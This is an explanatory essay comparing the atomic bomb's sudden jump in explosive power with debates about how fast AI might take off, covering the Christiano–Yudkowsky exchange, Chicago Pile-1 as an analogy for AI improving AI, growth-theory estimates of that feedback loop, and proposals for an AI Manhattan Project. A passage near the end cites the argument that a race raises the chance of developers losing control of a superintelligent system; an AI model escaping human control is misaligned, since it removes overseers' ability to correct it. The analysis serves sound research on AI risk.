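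Radioactive decay releases nuclear energy without a chain reaction, but too slowly to cause an explosion. Tritium has over a hundred thousand times the energy of TNT per kilogram, but half of it takes about twelve years to decay. A kilogram therefore gives off roughly a kilowatt at most, less than an electric kettle uses, while a kilogram of detonating TNT reaches hundreds of billions of watts. Radium decays even more slowly than tritium. A chain reaction also has to grow fast enough to cause an explosion. A reactor splits the same nuclei as a bomb and gets the same energy from them, but over months or years.

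AI Impacts is therefore right about the size of the jump, but its wording understates the importance of the chain reaction, without which there would have been no weapon. The LessWrong essay gives both as causes.

Grace gives a separate argument that the critical mass explains little of the jump. Nobody knew before the end of 1938 that concentrating uranium mattered, and the first test came less than seven years later. If nuclear bombs had improved gradually from feeble to powerful over that time, each year would still have brought roughly 1,000 years of progress at the old rate. Her figure relies on the same doubtful trend and assumes that the improvement would have been complete by 1945. But even if it had taken fifty years, each year would have brought 140 years of progress at the old rate.

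Because nuclear fuel holds so much more energy than chemical fuel, AI Impacts also expects a dramatic jump, at some far future time, in how densely people can store energy, though arguably not in what the energy costs. Nuclear power stations are a partial test, since they have used such fuel for decades. The LessWrong essay notes that they do not seem to have caused a major discontinuity, and suggests that war is unusually sensitive to energy density. A bomber has to carry its explosive to the target, while a power station on land gains little from lighter fuel.

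## The argument that AI could jump as explosives did, 2018 to 2026

Both sides cite the atomic bomb in a long-running argument about how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called *takeoff*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a gradual takeoff and argued for one in a 2018 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects a sudden one.

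### A cruder version comes first

Christiano argues that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than a good one and nearly as useful. If many people want the technology, somebody will build the cruder version first, and it will have changed the world by the time the good one arrives. So before any AI outdoes people at almost everything, a slightly worse one should have transformed the economy.

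Christiano also defines a "slow" takeoff numerically, as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

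When Christiano opened the essay to discussion, he wrote that the argument had a great historical record, "with nuclear weapons the biggest exception". He added that he would be pretty much persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons.

The bomb is an exception to only one of his premises, that a cruder version is much easier to build. A cruder bomb would still have been very useful, but it would have needed almost as much of the costly uranium or plutonium. For AI, the question is whether a cruder system is much cheaper than a good one.

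AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports Christiano's view. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The project has seen no convincing reason to expect a large discontinuity in AI beyond the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, though it considers the question open. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, put the base rate higher, having found discontinuities in about 24 per cent of the technologies he surveyed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5 per cent, because researchers had already worked on AI for sixty years and had probably found many of the easy improvements, and because a jump right at human level is a narrower prediction than a jump at any point.

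### What Yudkowsky and Christiano say about the bomb

Yudkowsky had used nuclear comparisons for years, but Grace pointed out in 2015 that they concerned the start of a chain reaction in a single reactor, not the strength of weapons. In written conversations with Christiano in September 2021, he also used the weapon itself, listing it with the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the evolution of humans as cases in which one group or species found something its predecessors lacked. Nobody had built a "preatomic bomb" that used most of the same ideas and had a tenth of the effect. Alexander makes the same point, writing that no "slightly worse nuke" came first as a warning.

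Christiano replied that he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels and nearly everything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano asked for another example of a technology whose impact had been so sudden. He considered the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible", and even that fell well short of what Yudkowsky predicted for AI. The Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars in modern money, and the bomb was not cost-effective at first. Christiano said that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made it a significant but not extreme improvement in destruction per dollar. The cost figures support him, since nuclear energy became clearly cheaper than TNT only in the 1950s.

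Yudkowsky thought this kind of accounting could explain anything away. He asked whether Christiano would also dismiss the atomic bomb, since somebody could surely draw a graph that made it look like business as usual by dividing the destruction by the whole industry's spending instead of by the number of bombs. He was right that such a graph exists. But energy per kilogram, the usual measure of the jump, is also a choice, and it shows one of the largest increases of any available measure. Damage per bomber, for example, rose only about a hundredfold.

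Yudkowsky uses the bomb to show that sudden jumps can happen, but he expects a larger one from AI. He bases that expectation mainly on human evolution and on the idea that AI will improve itself. He told Christiano that he is far more worried about AI than about nuclear weapons, and would not be if AI were just like them.

Alexander is wary of arguments by comparison because AI can be compared with so many things. Each side can always find an example, such as the Industrial Revolution for slow change or the bomb for fast change. He parodies the method by suggesting that AI will be slow because it sits inside a hard metal case, like a turtle.

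### Two researchers in the nineteenth century

Christiano assumes there were strong arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to bring a sudden jump in explosive power. A short fictional dialogue, written with the same debate in mind, lets readers judge such arguments as if they didn't know the outcome. In it, a gradualist and a catastrophist meet in the late nineteenth century to discuss the danger from future "Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives". Explosives have improved slowly for centuries, but the Sun is far more powerful than any of them, and the two researchers disagree about whether this suggests a vastly stronger explosive is possible.

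The author later explained in a comment that readers were supposed to forget that nuclear weapons exist and ask whose arguments made sense given what people knew at the time. Ordinary explosives stand for today's machine-learning programs, and the Sun stands for human intelligence, which exists even though no clear theory explains it. The dialogue also mentions a detailed account in which the Sun only looks like something new. That account stands for AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees.

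Real physicists of the period had good evidence that the Sun was not burning. It gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and at that rate the energy in a mass of TNT equal to the Sun's would last about 700 years. Lord Kelvin and Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that the Sun was slowly shrinking under its own gravity, which could keep it shining for tens of millions of years. Many geologists thought the Earth was older than that. A careful researcher could therefore have suspected an unknown source of energy, but only by rejecting a respectable explanation that didn't need one.

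A reader objected that the Sun's power is very low for its size, so nobody could have inferred from it that a huge burst of energy was possible. A resting human body does give off thousands of times more heat per kilogram than the Sun. But the objection is about power, and nuclear weapons differed from earlier explosives in their energy per kilogram. The Sun was evidence that a fuel could hold a great deal of energy per kilogram, but not that there was any way to release it quickly.

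The Sun was also evidence for the wrong reaction, because it fuses ordinary hydrogen, which reacts far too slowly for a weapon. The catastrophist would have been right about the energy, but partly by luck. Similarly, the human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show that current methods are close to it or that the final progress toward it will be sudden.

Other readers complained that the example was chosen with hindsight. A catastrophist of the time could have argued just as well that everyone would soon own a jetpack or travel routinely to Mars, and would have been wrong. Telling readers to forget the outcome does not fully answer this, because the author knew the outcome when picking explosives. A fairer test would list many natural phenomena that outdid the technology of their day and count how often inventors closed the gap in one leap. Bird flight would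 count as a case where they did not, since the first aeroplanes flew much worse than birds.

### What atomic masses could have predicted

In another online discussion of technological history, a reader recommended studying a technology's physical limits instead of its past trends. He argued that anyone who compared the mass of uranium with the masses of its fission products could have predicted how important nuclear weapons would be, but that no one could have predicted it from the improvement of conventional explosives.

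He is right about the trend. At the old growth rate of 0.11 per cent a year, the best explosive of 1945 would have been about 1.81 times as strong per kilogram as TNT, up from 1.80 in 1942. Fat Man's power per kilogram was about 2,500 times that forecast.

However, an estimate based on atomic masses would have been too high, and by an even larger factor. Atomic masses give the energy of complete fission, which is about 4,000 times what Fat Man released per kilogram of bomb. That figure is an upper limit and can't be used to predict how close the first attempt will come to it.

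Masses do not show which nuclei would work in a bomb, either. Splitting a lead nucleus in half would also release more than 100 million electronvolts, but lead does not sustain a chain reaction. A forecaster who relied on masses alone would have expected half the elements to make extremely powerful bombs. Physicists knew the necessary masses by 1935 but did not foresee fission.

The MAUD Committee's forecast of July 1941 came much closer, within a factor of about three, but the masses were only one of several inputs to it. By then the physicists knew that uranium-235 would fission and roughly how much they needed, and they had thought about the gun that would fire the pieces together.

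The reader's suggestion for computing was the *Landauer limit*, the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is

$$E = kT\ln 2 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{J}$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. A current AI chip uses a little under a trillionth of a joule for one arithmetical operation, a few hundred million times as much. Each operation involves many bits, so the real room for improvement is smaller, but it is still large. The trouble is that cheaper operations are not the same as greater ability. Nobody has a formula for how much better a program would do physics if it could perform a million times as many operations. In nuclear physics the missing mass gives the energy directly.

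Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error in guessing the next word will fall as they make the model larger. But they can't tell from that error when the model will learn to do a particular job, which is what a forecaster would want to know.

Shah and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, disagreed about whether the argument about AI needs an equivalent of atomic masses. Bensinger held that once people know a bomb will use a new kind of physics, the history of boats and buildings is almost no help in estimating its strength. He thought the same reasoning applied to AI that can do science, with human intelligence as the known example. Shah accepted the point about new physics, but said that without it, nobody would expect anything special when bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium. He saw no equivalent of new physics in AI, because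 he saw no reason to think a brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. If he is right, human intelligence shows how far AI can progress on its existing path, but gives no reason to expect a jump along the way.

### AI and the bomb, feature by feature

| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known gap | Fission releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT | A large gap between chips and physical limits, but no measured gap in ability |
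| Weak versions | Possible, but nearly as expensive as strong ones | Companies have sold them for years |
| Theory of the jump's size | Right to within a factor of about three, four years ahead | None |
| Cost of a trial | All the plutonium available by the end of June 1945 | Low for small models, very high for the largest |
| Earlier progress | One doubling in about 620 years | Fast, on nearly every measure |

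The bomb and AI differ most in their weak versions. In 2021, Christiano expected coding assistants to start out nearly useless and become steadily more valuable. They have since become ordinary commercial products, which fits his account well but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said he would not be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Yudkowsky also expects regulators to keep many useful systems off the market, and thinks the most important AI could be an odd prototype outside the main line of investment. In his view, the atomic bomb was such a project, outside the mainstream of military research.

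An AI developer can train a hundred small models before a large one, whereas Los Alamos built no weak device, partly because it had so little material. The two cases are more alike at the frontier, where AI developers make few attempts and the steps between them can be big. Alexander notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as GPT-2. A developer that multiplies its spending in one step could produce a jump even if ability rises smoothly with money. Christiano accepts this, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

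Something similar had already happened in the board game Go. Programs had improved slowly while only a few individuals and small groups worked on them, until the company DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power into the problem. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's best program made about sixteen years' worth of progress in five years. After adjusting for better hardware and inflated ratings, he concluded that it was roughly ten years ahead of schedule, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

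### A steady index and a score that leapt

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that AI progress sped up in 2024 but has not jumped suddenly since. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's later estimate, from September 2026, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

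ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The last column divides each score by its distance from 100 per cent, which gives the odds of success if the score is treated as a success rate.

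| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage long tasks. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the score to compare with those of other models. The gap between the two scores shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

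A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like this because a test score runs only from 0 to 100 per cent. If a child learns to jump one centimetre higher each month, the child's success rate at clearing a 120-centimetre bar will stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly to nearly 100 per cent, even though the child improves at the same pace throughout.

The odds in the table fit this explanation. They rose about 86-fold in the roughly four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, so they roughly tripled every month in both periods. Three points from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, but they show no extra burst of progress in September. The foundation also designed the puzzles to be hard for AI, so the scores were bound to start low.

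For the same reason, the 125-fold rise in the score is not comparable to the jump in explosives. A score of 0.5 per cent can rise at most 200-fold, to 100 per cent. Energy per kilogram had no such limit nearby, and a factor of 2,500 means the same thing wherever the measurement starts. ARC-AGI-3 also dates only from March 2026, so there is no long earlier trend from which to calculate a discontinuity.

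The index rises so steeply, at 14 points a year, that a jump equal to ten years of progress would have to be 140 points. The rise from GPT-4, which scored about 126 in March 2023, to Astra was 41 points. An AI could become alarmingly more capable overnight and still not reach the ten-year threshold, which a balloon passed in 1803 by less than doubling the altitude record.

Such an index is also smooth partly because it combines many tests, which averages out leaps on any one of them. A point on the scale has no fixed practical value. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of progress is the same. Christiano's argument is about usefulness, which the index does not measure.

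Two years of steady progress also do not rule out a break, just as Fat Man could not have been predicted from the record of chemical explosives. A leap on one set of puzzles is equally poor evidence that a break is coming, since it can happen at any point on a steady trend. If a much more capable system appeared, existing tests might understate the change, because scores cannot rise once a model answers every question correctly.

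## The chain reaction and the Manhattan Project as comparisons with AI, 2008 to 2026

People also compare AI that helps build better AI to a nuclear chain reaction, and a government program for advanced AI to the Manhattan Project. Both comparisons could hold even if the first nuclear bombs had been no more powerful per kilogram than TNT.

### Chicago Pile-1

The first self-sustaining artificial nuclear chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. Enrico Fermi's team had built the world's first nuclear reactor there, Chicago Pile-1, by stacking layers of graphite and natural uranium. Its control rods, strips of wood covered with cadmium foil, absorbed neutrons.

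A pile's behaviour depends on its *multiplication factor*, *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. One neutron from outside leads to *k* neutrons, then *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is finite:

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The total is 10 neutrons at *k* = 0.9 and 100 at *k* = 0.99. At *k* = 1 the reaction keeps going without any neutrons from outside, and above 1 it grows.

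Fermi had the last control rod pulled out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as it should when the multiplication factor *k* is slightly below 1, and he predicted where the pen on the chart would stop. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes, and he let the pile run for 28 minutes.

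With *k* so close to 1, a doubling takes about 1,150 generations. Most neutrons in such a pile cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, and if all neutrons did, the count might have doubled every second or so. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come out seconds later, as the fragments of the split nuclei decay. These late neutrons lengthen the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second, so Fermi had time to control the pile by hand. If *k* had been above about 1.0065, the reaction could have grown without the late neutrons, far too fast for anyone to control by hand.

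### Yudkowsky's pile and Grace's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky told this story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might advance. He wanted to show that a regular, repetitive process can change abruptly. A reaction dies out in a pile with *k* at 0.9994 and grows in one with *k* at 1.0006, though the two piles look almost the same. AI that improves AI might likewise achieve little while each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, then advance rapidly once each leads to more than one.

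Grace replied in 2015 that this analogy is unrelated to the jump in the strength of explosives. The move from chemical to nuclear energy, which made the bomb so powerful, has no obvious counterpart in AI.

Chicago Pile-1 supports her argument. It produced about half a watt that day from some 45 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, less heat per kilogram than the Sun produces. Its chain reaction sustained itself even at this low power, so Fat Man's advantage over TNT is no evidence that AI will improve itself in a runaway process.

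The story is also a poor example of a surprise, because Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. The total number of neutrons is 1/(1−*k*), so the reciprocal of that number falls towards zero as *k* approaches 1. Anyone who measured the neutrons in the unfinished pile could therefore tell well in advance how near it was to sustaining a chain reaction.

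A reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly objected that Fermi had a precise mechanism and could test its predictions, while Yudkowsky had no model that gave numbers. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He still thought it worth asking, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?" He added that economists did not seem to study where discoveries come from, and commenters pointed him to growth theory, which studies this.

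### An estimate from growth theory

Economists have since used that theory to estimate something close to *k* for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better AI helps researchers find more efficient training methods, and those methods produce better AI from the same computing power. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or hardware, if

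$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of methods on AI} > 1$$

The return to research is how fast methods improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have been tripling every year, which makes this term 1. They measure AI ability by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tripling the efficiency of training adds about 7 points, which makes the last term about 6.5 in their units. The middle term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

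The estimate of what actually happens is much rougher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's own engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

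Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, well below 1. By the formula for the pile, a loop of this strength would still eventually multiply the effect of any extra researchers or computers by 1/(1−0.56), or about 2.3.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the real loop may be weaker. But other inputs could be wrong in the opposite direction. They take the yearly tripling of efficiency from a 2024 estimate for the main stage of training, but also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort is still only tripling, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate.

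The 9 per cent is also an average over all 16 points. If AI doubled productivity over the first twelve points and doubled it again over the last four, the last four were worth about 17 per cent each, which is above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing. Two of them, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. "Currently too weak" is a reasonable best guess, but errors in the data could easily be large enough to reverse it.

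### What the laboratories measure

The companies' own figures show AI doing much more of their research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers at points where a research project could go several ways. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

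None of these figures is a multiplication factor. More lines of code need not mean more progress, and a share can grow 100-fold if it started out tiny. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had saved them time. Those tools are now old, but the result is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

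A better test would be to change the AI and see what happens to the research. Yudkowsky suggested a similar test for computer chips in another 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much later the next chip would arrive if engineers at the chip-maker Intel had only computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had sealed machines from 2018. He didn't know the answer. An AI company could run part of this experiment now by giving some of its teams last year's model, and Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of this kind.

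### Harder problems, delays and shared discoveries

In a pile, one uranium-235 nucleus splits as easily as the next until the fuel runs low, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves software to a robot that helps pick apples, and so far the robots have mostly taken the low apples. Some gains also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The loop could therefore be above 1 for a while, produce a spurt of progress, and then fall below 1 again.

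Testing ideas also takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with experiments taking most of the rest. If AI produced ideas faster than anyone could test them, it would speed up progress much less than expected from its ability. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives full automation of AI research a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028, but because of this limit on testing, even full automation would not guarantee that progress accelerates.

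Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds these differences into a multiplication factor for research:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much research productivity could rise with better AI, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. When *R* is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next.

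Burtsev ran the model with a half-year delay between an improvement and its effect on research. Without feedback, it reached human-level AI after 24 years and a much higher level 72 years later. With the strongest feedback he tried, these times fell to four and a half years and less than six months. Even in a run where *R* never rose above 1, so that the feedback was too weak to run away, the higher level arrived about 22 years sooner than without feedback. Nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ*, and he chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

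The length of each cycle limits how fast AI can improve in this model, much as late neutrons slowed the reaction in Chicago. However much money goes into research, gains can multiply by at most *R* in each cycle. If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, they can double at most every six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that AI ability can become infinite by some date in a model only if the cycle time shrinks towards zero. Even in an atomic bomb, neutron generations do not keep getting shorter.

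Slow cycles give people time to react, but they also make the change hard to notice. Fermi could see within minutes that his pile had become critical. Burtsev points out that AI research just above the threshold would at first look like ordinary fast progress, and that fast progress can also happen well below it. A steep rise in test scores therefore doesn't show whether AI research has crossed the threshold.

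Measurements at one company might miss the threshold. The two pieces of uranium in Little Boy could not sustain a chain reaction until a gun fired one into the other. Similarly, two AI companies that learn from each other can sustain a chain of improvements that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each improvement at either company leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Together, the companies produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one, while either alone would produce only 0.7.

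### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is about who should build advanced AI, and how. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He compared AGI to the fission bomb and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that the fission bomb was a more efficient way to do what fleets of bombers already did, while the hydrogen bomb could annihilate a country.

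This is a fair description of the weapons' total power, since the first full fusion test released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. But the test came seven years after Hiroshima, and Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead to superintelligence much sooner, because automated researchers would do a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less. Fission bombs set off hydrogen bombs but did not help anyone design them, so the nuclear example does not support his timing, which depends on the feedback loop in AI research.

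In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, and it wanted the Defense Department to give them its highest priority for supplies. It did not say what the program would cost.

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to use AI for scientific research, with the government's own data and supercomputers, but does not call for a government AGI. The department owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which date from the Manhattan Project.

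### Money, ownership and secrecy

Private companies already spend far more on AI than the United States spent on the bomb. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $36 billion in today's money, so at that rate the four companies spend as much every two and a half weeks.

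| | Manhattan Project | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.9 billion to the end of 1945 | About $725 billion planned by four companies in one year |
| Share of US output | About 0.4% in 1944 | A little over 2% |
| Developers | One project, with British help | Several companies in the United States and China |
| Source of money | The US government | Mostly investors, lenders and the companies' other businesses |
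| Owner of the result | The US government | The companies |
| Secrecy | Officially secret until Hiroshima | Products on sale; many methods secret; some models free to download |
| Use before completion | None | Paying customers for each version |

The AI figure includes some spending on ordinary computing and on buildings abroad, but it leaves out salaries and spending by every other company. Correcting for these would hardly change the conclusion, because the companies' spending as a share of national output is more than five times the Manhattan Project's.

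The Manhattan Project and AI companies both spent most of their money on industrial plant, which for AI means data centres. But a half-finished uranium plant produced nothing that anyone could use, while AI companies sell each model and use its success to raise money for the next. According to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investment still pays for most of the leading laboratories' spending, although their revenue has been roughly tripling each year. The bomb needed a government mainly because it required huge spending before any return, and that reason is therefore much weaker for AI.

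The Manhattan Project and the commission's AI program differ more clearly in ownership than in who does the work. Private firms such as DuPont and Tennessee Eastman also built and ran plants for the bomb, but the government owned the plants and everything they made. Under the commission's approach, the government would pay AI companies without necessarily owning their models.

A government could still offer powers that companies lack. In 1942 the army took the land it needed at Oak Ridge and moved the residents out. American companies now have to persuade local people, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 data-centre projects that fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, more than twice the cost of the Manhattan Project. A government could also impose secrecy, but thousands of people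 at rival companies already know about the work, and even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its bomb design from Soviet spies.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against a race to build superintelligence. Governments would race only if they thought the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but that belief would also give a country falling behind good reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finished. Hurrying would also make the developers more likely to lose control of the system, and a project that succeeded would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the reasons for racing are better reasons to cooperate, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

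Nuclear history supports part of this argument. Fear of a German bomb drove the first programs, and reports of those programs led the Soviet Union to spend more, so a public American effort to win a race to AGI could well push China into racing. But the Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop its bomb. The two were allies until 1945, and the few bombs the United States had in the late 1940s did not give it a decisive advantage. The danger that Katzke and Futerman describe depends on superintelligence being much more decisive than the early atomic bomb, which supporters of a race also believe.

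MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the Manhattan Project to illustrate a different problem, the speed of events. They imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima about three months after starting the project. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the real crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.
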